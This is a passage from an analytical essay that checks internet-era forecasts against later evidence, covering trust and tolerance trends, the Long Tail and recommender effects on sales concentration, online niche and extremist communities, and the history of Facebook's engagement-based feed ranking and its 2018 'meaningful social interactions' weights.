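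A more serious problem is that most of the statements contained several claims, as Fox and colleagues admitted. The statement on filtering contained at least three: most people will filter out opposing views, this will polarize debate, and consensus will become difficult or impossible. A respondent might think each claim 60 percent likely, given the claims before it. The chance of all three would then be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so the respondent should disagree with the statement despite finding every step likely. One respondent complained that the questions kept assuming A would cause B and B would cause C.

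The table separates the claims and lists the kind of evidence that could settle each.

| Subject | Separate claims | What could score them |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist groups | They solidify; they gain members; online networks are the reason | Counts of groups and members, though secretive groups are hard to count |
| Civic involvement | Memberships rise substantially; the internet is the reason | The same membership questions asked in about 2004 and 2014; comparisons of places that got access early and late |
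| Networks and trust | Networks grow far beyond the past; trust rises as a result | Surveys of people's contacts; the long-running survey question on trust |
| Political filtering | Most people filter; debate polarizes; consensus fails | Browsing records; polarization surveys; no agreed measure of consensus |
| Tolerance | Attitudes soften; violence, strife and hate crimes fall; exposure is the reason | Attitude surveys; crime records; experiments on exposure |
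| Intelligence | People become smarter; they make better choices | Test scores for the first, in part; nothing general for the second |
| One's own social life | The internet has been mostly positive for the respondent, and will be more so | Asking the same 895 people again |

Later sections take up the evidence on extremist communities, political filtering and well-being. That leaves trust, civic membership and tolerance.

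### Trust, membership and tolerance since

The best data are on trust. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018, and was 34 percent again in a Pew poll of 2023–24. Each recent generation has also been less trusting than the one before it. There is no sign of the rise in trust that 39 percent of the 2004 respondents agreed would happen. A comparison that starts in 1972 can't show how much of the fall came after 2004, let alone what caused it. Silver and colleagues list the internet as one possible cause among many, including inequality and political polarization. When Pew put the question to the same 4,000 or so people in 2020 and 2025, slightly more had gained trust than lost it. Those who didn't live comfortably were more likely to have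 lost it, which suggests that money affects trust.

With no evidence that ties the fall to the internet, the verdict on trust is undecided, not reversed.

Civic membership is harder to judge. The 2004 statement covered professional, social, sports, political and religious groups, "and perhaps even bowling leagues", a reference to *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam's book on the decline of American civic life. A fair test would need to cover the whole list, because a fall in churchgoing could hide a rise in sports club membership. The related trends that Silver and colleagues describe mostly suggest decline. Over the long term, Americans have become less likely to identify with a religion and now spend more time alone. The share who know most or all of their neighbors fell from three in ten in 2018 to about a quarter. But identifying with a religion is different from joining a congregation, and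 the figures on neighbors start four years after the forecast's deadline. This forecast also remains undecided, although Levine's expectation looks more accurate than the hopeful one.

Unlike most forecasts of social effects, the statement on tolerance included measures for testing it. But it did not specify a country, and the measures can move in different directions. Hate crime figures also depend on whether victims go to the police and how carefully the police keep records. Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) cites a Southern Poverty Law Center count of more than 1,000 active hate groups in the United States in early 2019. That count shows no trend without a 2008 figure for comparison, and the number of groups is a poor measure of the number of attacks. Meanwhile, tolerance of some minorities grew. Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had rejected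 the statement in 2008, remarked in 2020 on how fast acceptance of gay marriage had spread.

So the question about tolerance is also undecided. The 56 percent who rejected the statement did not predict that tolerance would decline, and they would be right if any part of the statement proved false, so they deserve only modest credit for caution.

### What respondents said in 2020

For the same look-back, Elon University interviewed nine of the earlier respondents in the last months of 2020. Cascio, the most self-critical of them, said he had entirely missed "the impact of the internet on emotion", and called this a failing of forecasters generally. They had seen the internet as a technology of the mind and had taken "mind" to mean intelligence. The mistake was natural, because blogs and similar tools in the 2000s mainly made information easier to find. Cascio now thought the internet was mostly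 a medium for interaction. He said arguing with someone on Facebook did far more harm to his thinking than following links through Wikipedia.

He was right that few people were looking for this, but a few were. In Elon University's *The 2010 Survey*, Larry Press, of California State University, had written that emotional and personality changes would probably be more marked than changes in intelligence. An anonymous respondent thought Facebook, not Google, would make people stupid, because they would be "breathing each other's (factually incorrect) exhaust". The survey asked only whether people would become smarter, so neither idea could affect the percentages the press reported.

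Boese had expected polarization to increase, but the outcome still surprised her. She had thought that hostility on this scale needed the social distance of being online, and had not foreseen that it would spread to face-to-face life. She also recalled that the social feed and algorithmic personalization were not yet powerful when she answered. Carr said that research since 2010 had broadly supported him.

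Nine people gave these opinions during a pandemic and around a bitter American election, and some of them were judging their own forecasts. The opinions are better evidence of what forecasters had overlooked than of the internet's effects.

Cascio also reconsidered the niche forecast. He still thought it was arguably correct that the internet lets marginalized groups find each other and form communities. But he said it was a mistake to treat this as inherently good and forget that some groups are marginal because they are harmful. However, 48 percent of the 2004 respondents had agreed with a warning about such groups.

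## Niche markets and niche communities, 2004 to 2026

In 2004 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, predicted that attention and money would spread from hits to obscure books, songs and films. This was a forecast about markets, and people often confuse it with the niche forecast, that people with rare interests would find one another. Either could come true without the other, since someone can watch hundreds of silent films online without ever meeting another fan, and a thriving fan club can spend all its time on the hits.

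### The Long Tail

In *The Long Tail*, an article he expanded into a book in 2006, Anderson began with the cost of shelf space. A record store had to sell at least two copies of a CD a year to justify stocking it, and a cinema had to draw about 1,500 people to a film over two weeks. Those customers also had to live nearby. About 1.7 million Indians lived in the United States, yet the Hindi film *Lagaan*, a favorite with online raters, opened there on two screens. An online shop can list almost anything, because a database entry costs next to nothing and the buyers can be anywhere. Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, was sending customers nearly 100,000 Bollywood films a month.

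In *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008), Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School separated two claims in Anderson's book. She wrote that Anderson expected the tail of the sales curve to get longer, because shops would list more titles, and fatter, because people who could find what suited them would buy fewer hits. He expected the niches together to outsell the hits eventually.

The table extends an example from Anderson's 2006 blog post *The Backlash, Chapter 1*. A shop stocks 1,000 titles and makes half its sales from the top 100. An online rival lists 100,000 titles and makes a quarter of its sales from the top 100. The other figures in the table are hypothetical.

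| Titles, by sales rank | Share of the shop's sales | Share of the online rival's sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | Not stocked | 30% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | Not stocked | 20% |

Titles that the shop doesn't stock make up half of the online sales, so buying has spread out. But the top 10 percent of titles account for 50 percent of the shop's sales and 80 percent of the online rival's, so by that measure buying has become more concentrated. Anderson argued that percentages of titles are meaningless when a catalog can grow without limit. This seems right for his purposes, since his claim was about what happens when shelf space no longer limits what is sold. But the percentages would still be useful to a musician estimating the odds of being heard.

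In 2004 Anderson wrote that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000 titles, about the number an average Barnes & Noble carried. He later conceded, in *The beginner's guide to critiquing the Long Tail*, that the analysis had undercounted the best sellers, and lowered his figure from 57 percent to 25. Erik Brynjolfsson, who had worked on the balkanization model, returned to the question with Hu and Smith in *A Longer Tail?*, which estimated the shape of Amazon's sales in 2008. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Statistical meaning of The Long Tail* (2010), they put books ranked below 100,000 at 36.7 percent of sales, whereas their older model would have put them at about 83 percent. The exact share is doubtful because the estimates are so sensitive to the model, but in both revised figures the more popular titles still made up most sales. Readers nevertheless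 gained substantially from access to such obscure books, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *From Niches to Riches* valued at over $1 billion a year.

### Why the hits survived

Elberse examined three months of listening in 2006 on Rhapsody, a subscription music service that Anderson had often cited. The top 10 percent of its million tracks accounted for 78 percent of plays, and the top 1 percent for 32 percent. Elberse noted that 1 percent of a million tracks is about the entire music stock of a typical Wal-Mart. The remaining 68 percent of plays therefore went to music beyond what such a store would carry, which favors Anderson's theory despite the concentration at the top. Marginal Revolution's *Has “The Long Tail” been refuted?* (2008) emphasized this point and concluded that the theory might be oversold but that her data did not refute it.

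Her evidence on change over time is harder to answer. She and Felix Oberholzer-Gee followed nearly 5,500 home videos from 2000 to 2005. The number of titles that sold only a few copies in a given week almost doubled, but the number that sold none quadrupled. The number of titles in the top 10 percent of weekly sales fell by more than half.

She also looked at who rented obscure titles at Quickflix, an Australian DVD service. Customers who rented at least one film from the least popular tenth of the catalog still took more than a third of their rentals from the most popular tenth, and only 8 percent from the least popular. They were mostly heavy renters, averaging 50 rentals in six months, compared with 20 among customers who had rented a popular title. Obscure films also got lower ratings on average. These findings count against Anderson's idea that hits were popular largely because shops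 had hidden the alternatives.

Hits also arise because people pay attention to what others choose. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website that offered free downloads of 48 songs by unknown bands. Their two experiments had 14,341 participants in total, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers. In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world's download counts started at zero, so any large differences between the worlds had to come from chance and from people copying one another.

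Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. They were also less predictable, because different songs did well in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs, judged by the independent group's choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the others. Inequality was greater in the second experiment, which listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, than in the first, which showed them in random order on a grid. The share of female participants also rose from 36 to 74 percent between the two experiments, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each. A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

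So a shop with unlimited stock may still sell mostly hits if it shows customers what is popular. Anderson had expected software to counteract this by guiding people toward niche products. His main example was *Touching the Void*, a book about a mountaineering accident. It was nearly forgotten, but became a best seller after Amazon began suggesting it to readers of a newer mountaineering book.

Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar of the Wharton School built a model in which recommendations usually do the opposite. In Fleder and Hosanagar's *Recommender Systems and their Impact on Sales Diversity*, similar customers choose between two products, white and black. Left alone, 70 percent would choose white. The recommender nearly always suggests whichever has sold more so far, and customers follow it half the time. If white is ahead, it gets everyone who follows the advice and 70 percent of everyone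 else:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

If enough early customers happen to buy black, the recommender starts suggesting black, and white's share of purchases falls to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. In simulations, white's share ended near 85 percent in about three-quarters of runs and near 35 percent in the rest. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all sales, rose from 0.20 without recommendations to an average of 0.30 with them.

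The 2009 journal version, *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, adds that each person's choices can become more varied while total sales become less varied. If a service introduces a thousand jazz fans to the same album, each fan discovers something new, but jazz sales become more concentrated. This may be why people who feel that recommendations have broadened their taste find the result hard to believe.

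A large experiment supported the model. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) used data from a North American retailer that randomly varied whether customers saw recommendations. The data covered 1.1 million users and 82,290 products. Recommendations based on what other customers had viewed or bought made overall sales less diverse. Niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained more, so niche products lost market share.

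An experiment at Spotify had different results. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz and colleagues compared podcast recommendations tailored to each user's music with recommendations of whatever was popular in the user's demographic group. Tailoring raised podcast streams by about 29 percent. It made the average person's listening about 12 percent less diverse but listening across all users about 6 percent more diverse, a pattern that resembles the balkanization Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had described. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. The retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations, whereas Spotify's saw popular podcasts, and almost any tailoring will make people's choices differ more than showing them all the same hits.

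By the end of 2025, streaming services held 253 million tracks, according to Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026). About 541,000 of them, or 0.2 percent, accounted for 49.4 percent of streams. This is extreme concentration by percentage of titles, but the tail is still large on Anderson's preferred measure, the share of demand that goes to titles a physical store wouldn't stock. He estimated that an average record store carried about 40,000 tracks. In 2025, tracks with between 1 and 10 million streams each, all ranked below roughly the top 70,000, drew at least 1.18 trillion of the year's 5.1 trillion streams, or 23 percent. Tracks with fewer streams added to that share.

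Anderson had also written that songs found an audience as fast as Rhapsody added them, even if that audience was only a few people a month. That is no longer true. Luminate's figures imply that about 55 million tracks had no streams at all in 2025, and Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026) reports that 88 percent of tracks had fewer than 1,000. Some of these were new, since services receive an average of 106,000 new tracks a day.

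### People who found one another

The forecast that niche communities would form online can be right even if sales of products don't change. Kevin Kelly's *From Places to Spaces* (1998) gave a fairly typical version. Kelly wrote that meteorite collectors, Egyptologists, cancer patients and speakers of Klingon, for whom mass markets had no place, were gathering online. He predicted that networked amateurs would outdo professionals at finding comets and fossils. He also expected mass broadcasting to survive, because news travels slowly through a network of equals.

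Patients provide some of the best evidence. Spontaneous coronary artery dissection is a tear in an artery of the heart, and one hospital may see very few cases. Members of an online support group for the condition asked doctors at the Mayo Clinic to study it. Tweet and colleagues (2011) report in *Spontaneous Coronary Artery Dissection* that they recruited all 12 patients for a pilot study within a week of ethical approval. Recruiting even 12 patients without the group would probably have taken far longer.

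Wicks and colleagues (2012) surveyed people with epilepsy who used the website PatientsLikeMe. Before joining, 30 percent had known nobody else with epilepsy to talk to, and 63 percent of those now knew at least one such person. Respondents had chosen to join the site and answer the survey, so the figures can't be taken as typical of everyone with epilepsy. But because respondents could say whom they had known before joining, it is unusually clear what their situation would have been without the site.

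Young people who are gay, bisexual or transgender may also know nobody like themselves nearby. *Out Online* (2013), a survey of 5,680 American students by the advocacy group GLSEN and its partners, found that half of the LGBT students had at least one close friend they knew only online, compared with 19 percent of the other students. But 42 percent of the LGBT students had also been bullied or harassed online, compared with 15 percent of the others.

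Kelly's forecast about amateurs also has a good example in Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sorted photographs of galaxies by shape. Volunteers noticed some small green objects and began collecting them on the site's forum. *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas* (Cardamone et al., 2009) showed that they were a rare class of compact galaxies forming stars at a very high rate. Professional astronomers did the analysis, so the volunteers helped the experts more than they outdid them.

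These cases show that such groups exist, but are weak evidence of how people sort themselves in general. *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (2021), by Isaac Waller and Ashton Anderson, analyzed 5.1 billion comments made over 14 years in 10,000 communities on Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums. Their method places two communities close together if many of the same people comment in both. It then takes two communities that differ mainly in one respect, such as one for asking men questions and one for asking women questions, and scores every other community by where it falls on the line between them. This let them measure how far communities leaned by age, gender or American political party without knowing who the users were.

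Waller and Anderson found that political discussion on Reddit became much more polarized around the 2016 election, but that individual users seldom did. Newcomers accounted for a disproportionate share of the change. This finding fits the niche forecast, and Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model, better than it fits Sunstein's argument that like-minded groups push their members to extremes. But it doesn't rule out Sunstein's argument, because researchers can't tell from comments what people believe or what happened to them before they joined.

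### The groups nobody had hoped for

The experts who agreed in 2004 that groups of zealots would grow online had good grounds for it. Someone whose neighbors would be appalled by his views has as much reason to look for company online as someone with a rare disease. Stormfront, a white supremacist forum that a former Ku Klux Klan leader opened in 1995, had more than 300,000 registered members by 2015, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center. Registration doesn't show that a member was active, and many may have visited once out of curiosity, but few local groups of this kind could have had even a small fraction of that many members.

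It is harder to establish whether such communities change their members than to measure their size. One approach is to study what happens when a platform closes them. In 2015, Reddit banned several abusive communities, including one for mocking fat people and one for racism against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that many of the users left Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent. Hate speech did not rise significantly in the Reddit forums they moved to. This suggests that the banned communities had encouraged hate speech as well as hosting it, although members may have kept their opinions and stopped voicing them.

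*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examines two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both shrank and attracted fewer newcomers. In one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, the remaining users showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization than before.

Self-harm raises a similar problem. People who injure themselves may find online the only others who understand them, but they may also find encouragement to continue. Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019), in *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media*, surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 twice, a month apart. About 43 percent had seen self-harm content on Instagram, and about a fifth of those had looked for it. Exposure at the first survey predicted self-harm and suicidal thoughts at the second. People already at risk may be more likely to come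 across such posts, so the study can't prove that the posts caused harm, but it does show that material from these communities reached many people who had never looked for such a community.

### When the platform does the finding

Forecasters of niche communities expected people to search for groups and join them. Platforms now increasingly recommend posts from accounts that users have never followed. Judge James Boasberg, who ruled for Facebook and Instagram's owner, Meta, in an antitrust case in November 2025, found that Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. They spent some of the remaining time on groups and pages they had chosen, but much of it on recommended video.

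This could help people with rare interests, who no longer need to know what to search for. However, a person can satisfy an interest in meteorites by watching a hundred videos by strangers without getting to know another collector. The patients and Galaxy Zoo volunteers depended on meeting the same people repeatedly in one place.

Some evidence also suggests that recommendation favors the biggest creators. In *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025) studied the earnings of 104,719 creators on Patreon, where fans pay creators directly. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so its payments partly reflect attention won on other platforms. They fitted a curve to the top earners in which the density of creators at income x is proportional to 1/x^α, so a lower α means more inequality. Among creators who used only Instagram to reach their audience, α fell from about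 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. On such a curve, this means that among creators earning above a given high income, the share earning at least ten times that income rises from about 8 percent to 14 percent.

YouTube, Twitch and Facebook also moved toward greater inequality between 2018 and 2024. Recommendation is a plausible cause, as Strauss and colleagues say, but so are changes in who joined Patreon and in how readily each platform's users pay. TikTok, whose main feed relies heavily on recommendation, also shows strong concentration. In the sample of songs in *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?* (2024), the top tenth accounted for 76.5 percent of Spotify streams and 95.6 percent of the TikTok videos made with the songs. The TikTok figure does not measure how often those videos were watched. Nobody has yet measured how the shift toward greater inequality has affected membership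 of niche communities as a whole.

### A verdict on each forecast

Anderson's forecast was partly right. Works that no shop would have stocked now reach a substantial audience, clearly because of online distribution. But niche books didn't outsell the hits, home video sales became more concentrated among the most popular titles, and tens of millions of songs have no listeners.

The forecast that people would find niche communities online was correct for white supremacists as well as for patients and hobbyists. Licklider and Taylor also predicted that people would be happier in communities of common interest, but people can find such a community without becoming happier.

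## How feeds came to be ranked by predicted engagement, 2006 to 2018

The early forecasters assumed that people would choose what they read or instruct software to choose for them. In the decade after 2006, the companies running the large platforms took over most of the choosing, and they came to do it by predicting how each user would respond to each post.

### From News Feed to the ranked timeline

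Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006. Until then, users had to visit their friends' profiles one by one to see what had changed. The feed gathered these changes on one page. Hundreds of thousands of users joined a protest group because they felt exposed. Facebook added privacy settings but kept the feed. Users already produced more updates than the feed could fit, so Facebook's engineers decided by hand, largely by intuition, how much weight to give each kind of update.

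Facebook added the Like button in February 2009. Until then, most people who enjoyed a post did not comment on it, so Facebook knew little about what they thought. A like took one click, so the company could now record approval from far more of its users.

In April 2010, Facebook engineers explained to a conference of software developers how the feed chose posts. Their formula, EdgeRank, scored each post by adding up its "edges", meaning the interactions people had had with it, such as publishing it, commenting on it or liking it:

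score = Σ uₑ × wₑ × dₑ

For each interaction e, u is the affinity between the viewer and the person who interacted, w is the weight of that type of interaction, and d is a time decay that shrinks as the interaction gets older. Facebook didn't publish its values, so the ones in this example are made up. If your sister commented on a post yesterday, with an affinity of 0.9, a weight of 4 and a decay of 0.5, her comment adds 1.8 to the score. If an acquaintance liked the post a minute ago, with an affinity of 0.1, a weight of 1 and a decay of 1, the like adds 0.1, one-eighteenth as much as your sister's comment.

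EdgeRank scored interactions that had already happened. From about 2011, Facebook replaced it with machine learning models trained on records of past behavior to predict what a user would do next. By 2013, the company described a system with as many as 100,000 weights, too many to set by hand.

Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos that attracted clicks, and uploaders responded with misleading titles and thumbnails. That year it switched to recommending videos by expected watch time. It also set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and met it. Watch time is harder to inflate with a misleading thumbnail, because viewers who feel cheated leave, but it can include time that viewers later regret spending.

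Until February 2016, Twitter's feed was chronological, showing posts from followed accounts newest first. Twitter then introduced an optional timeline that put the tweets a user was most likely to care about at the top, and within weeks made it the default. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Instagram made a similar change that year, saying people were missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds. Engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by predicted engagement, was now the norm on the big platforms.

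### What a ranker does

Facebook described its ranker on its engineering blog, in *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm*. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. Gather the candidates. These are the posts that the user's friends, groups and pages have published since the last visit, along with older posts that the user never reached or that friends have since been discussing. The average is more than 1,000 posts per user per day. A quick model cuts them to about 500.
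2. Predict what the user will do. For each remaining post, models estimate the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. They draw on thousands of signals, such as the type of post and how often the user interacts with its author.
3. Multiply each probability by a weight, which sets how much that action is worth.
4. Add the results to get one score per post.
5. Sort the posts by score. A final pass adjusts the order so that, for example, the user doesn't get several videos in a row.

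If Y₁ to Yₖ are the predicted probabilities and w₁ to wₖ the weights, the score in the fourth step is

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Someone who hardly ever clicks Like has a near-zero predicted probability of liking any post, so likes have little influence on that person's feed.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes a ranker's predictions from the weights given to them. A model can predict more or less accurately how likely someone is to reply, but the company must judge how much a reply should count. A ranker could therefore predict perfectly and still produce a feed that its users dislike. Facebook's engineers wrote that they chose what to predict, and how much each prediction should count, partly by surveying people about which interactions they found meaningful. Such surveys bring stated preferences into the system, but they apply to types of action,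 such as comments in general, so they can't identify a particular argument that a user would rather not have had.

Because the terms are added together, any action can make up for any other at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility". Enough likely one-click reactions can put a post first even if nobody is likely to discuss it, and enough likely replies can do the same for a post that nobody is likely to enjoy.

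### Too many posts, and advertisers paying for attention

Ranking solved a problem with chronological feeds, which give the most space to the accounts that post most often. Suppose a user has 300 friends who each post twice a week and follows ten pages that each post 20 times a day. Every day brings about 86 posts from friends and 200 from pages, so pages would make up 70 percent of a chronological feed. A user who read only the latest 100 posts each evening would miss nearly two-thirds of what their friends had written. A ranked feed can put a cousin's wedding photograph from that morning above headlines that pages posted in the afternoon.

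People can't read every post, even from accounts they have chosen to follow. This is the limit on attention in Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model. In a chronological feed, the posts a user misses depend on when they log in.

Advertising influenced what the companies ranked for. Facebook made nearly all of its $86 billion in 2020 revenue by selling users' attention to advertisers, according to Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* report based on leaked documents. The company can show an advertisement only while someone is looking, so it earns more when people stay longer and come back more often. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, denied before Congress that increasing time spent had ever been the goal. But the company had for years warned investors that its revenue could fall significantly if users became less engaged, according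 to Gizmodo, which published a collection of the documents.

Engagement was also easy to measure. A company can test two versions of a ranker on random groups of users and compare their clicks the next day, but learning whether either version improved friendships could take years. Advertising is only part of the explanation, since Netflix relied heavily on ranking when it had subscribers and no advertisements. Any service with far more material than a person can look through has to order it somehow, and may care whether its customers come back.

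Facebook's employees also had doubts about ranking. In May 2018, one of them circulated a presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", answered "Probably", and added that even asking felt slightly blasphemous. Gizmodo reports that the employee called the evidence for ranking nearly universal, because use of Facebook fell immediately wherever the company switched ranking off. That drop is good evidence that people used ranked feeds more, but weaker evidence that ranking made them better off.

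The author also argued that ranking makes people less choosy about whom they accept as friends. In an unranked feed, a dull acquaintance's posts take up space, but ranking hides them. Friend lists then fill up with people who might one day post something interesting, which makes users less willing to share anything personal and gives bad content more routes to spread. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

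### Facebook's forecast about meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced one of its largest changes to the feed. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook had been ranking posts using signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. It would now also try to predict which posts would start conversations and give those priority, so that people would interact more with friends and family.

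Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement. He also expected the remaining time to be "more valuable", and said that this would be good for the community and the business in the long run. He reasoned that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with other people. Unlike Licklider and Taylor, Zuckerberg could test his forecast of social effects, because Facebook could change the feed for some users, leave it alone for others, and compare the two groups to estimate the effect.

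Employees also wanted the change because comments, likes and reshares had all fallen during 2017 and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. The company mentioned this reason less. Hagey and Horwitz report that the company feared users might eventually stop coming. A data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the decline had never really worked out its cause.

Facebook had a little over a month to choose the weights, according to an internal note described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It based them partly on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who they were interacting with than about the type of interaction. Facebook also used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts people wrote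 as a result.

The resulting measure was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. These were its points for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as love or anger), or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz; 5 or 30, depending on the kind of reply, according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

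Facebook could then multiply the total according to how close the people were. It halved the points for members of the same group and multiplied them by 0.3 for strangers. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, whether it was kind or hostile.

### Two posts under the 2018 weights

Suppose post A is a photograph of a new puppy, with 40 likes and 2 substantial comments. Post B is a provocative remark about immigration, with 10 likes, 12 angry reactions and 20 substantial comments, many of them hostile.

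Post A: (40 × 1) + (2 × 30) = 100

Post B: (10 × 1) + (12 × 5) + (20 × 30) = 670

Post B got fewer likes than post A but scores nearly seven times as high. Even if all of post B's interactions were between strangers, and all of post A's were between friends and counted in full, post B would score 670 × 0.3 = 201, which is still twice post A's score.

Facebook later reduced the weight of the angry reaction from 5 to 1.5, and then to zero. In this example the cuts lower post B's score only from 670 to 628 and then to 610, because 600 of its points come from comments. The cuts would affect a post with angry reactions but few comments much more. If post B had only one substantial comment, its original score would be 100, the same as the puppy post's, and would fall to 40 with anger set to zero.

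For simplicity, these sums use actions that people have already taken. A real ranker uses the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take each action. It learns to predict from past actions, so if posts like B usually attract long arguments, it will predict a high chance of a comment from people who tend to join in.

### The warnings inside the company

Some warnings came before the change. In 2017 Facebook began counting a reaction emoji as five likes because it assumed that choosing an emoji showed stronger feeling. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing an investigation by *The Washington Post*, reports that one employee asked whether this would put more controversial posts and fewer agreeable ones in the feed. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news.

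In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. Peretti cited a BuzzFeed article, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals were doing poorly. Peretti said the staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

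BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of that year, so it had a motive to complain, but Facebook's own researchers took the point seriously. According to Metz, an internal memo from November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, as did links to 13 other popular publishers and sites. Upsetting news might explain this correlation by causing both the clicks and the negative comments. The memo's argument about incentives doesn't depend on the cause, since a publisher that notices the pattern can profit from it.

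Political parties made similar complaints to Facebook. In an internal report of April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Hagey and Horwitz report that the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and that some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

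Politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and the Polish figures are an estimate by the people who wrote the posts. Still, parties in several countries said the same thing, even though it reflected badly on them. Hagey and Horwitz also cite the risk consultancy Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43 percent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in fall 2017. That increase is weak evidence about the effects of ranking, because Catalonia's attempt to secede would have caused bitter arguments on any platform.

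Facebook's data scientists attributed much of the trouble to reshares, which were unusually likely to contain misinformation and violent content. The ranker gave extra weight to posts that were likely to attract comments and shares as they were passed from person to person. Facebook removed that weight for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. When the head of a team working on these problems proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea. But according to the team leader's notes, he would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the measure Facebook had invented to represent meaningful interaction.

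Facebook also took years to cut the weight it gave to anger reactions. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that a proposal to lower the value of reactions failed at the last moment in 2019. Facebook cut the value to 1.5 points in 2020, and that September it announced internally that anger would soon be worth nothing. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. If that result is right, Facebook could have made this cut years earlier without reducing engagement.

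One of Facebook's penalties for a suspected bad post was to halve its score. This pushed most posts far down the feed, but not those with the highest scores. The average post scored a few hundred points, while some reached a billion, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the press reports. A post with a billion points would still have 500 million after the penalty and stay at the top.

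### Facebook's defense, and how the forecast fared

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true of the United States, but the researchers had made a narrower complaint, that the change made posts about politics and news angrier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that a team was working to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested various versions before launch, and that the change was not a "sea change" because likes, comments and shares had always counted. If so, engagement-based ranking in general may deserve more of the blame for what the documents describe than the 2018 weights do. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in a report carried by Canal Meio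 that the company still aimed to encourage interaction between family and friends, although it kept refining the formula.

As forecast, people interacted more than they would have without the change. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The evidence is mixed on whether people spent less time there, as Zuckerberg expected. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, while Metz cites a 2019 research note in which time spent looking at News Feed rose during 2018. The two reports may be based on different measures.

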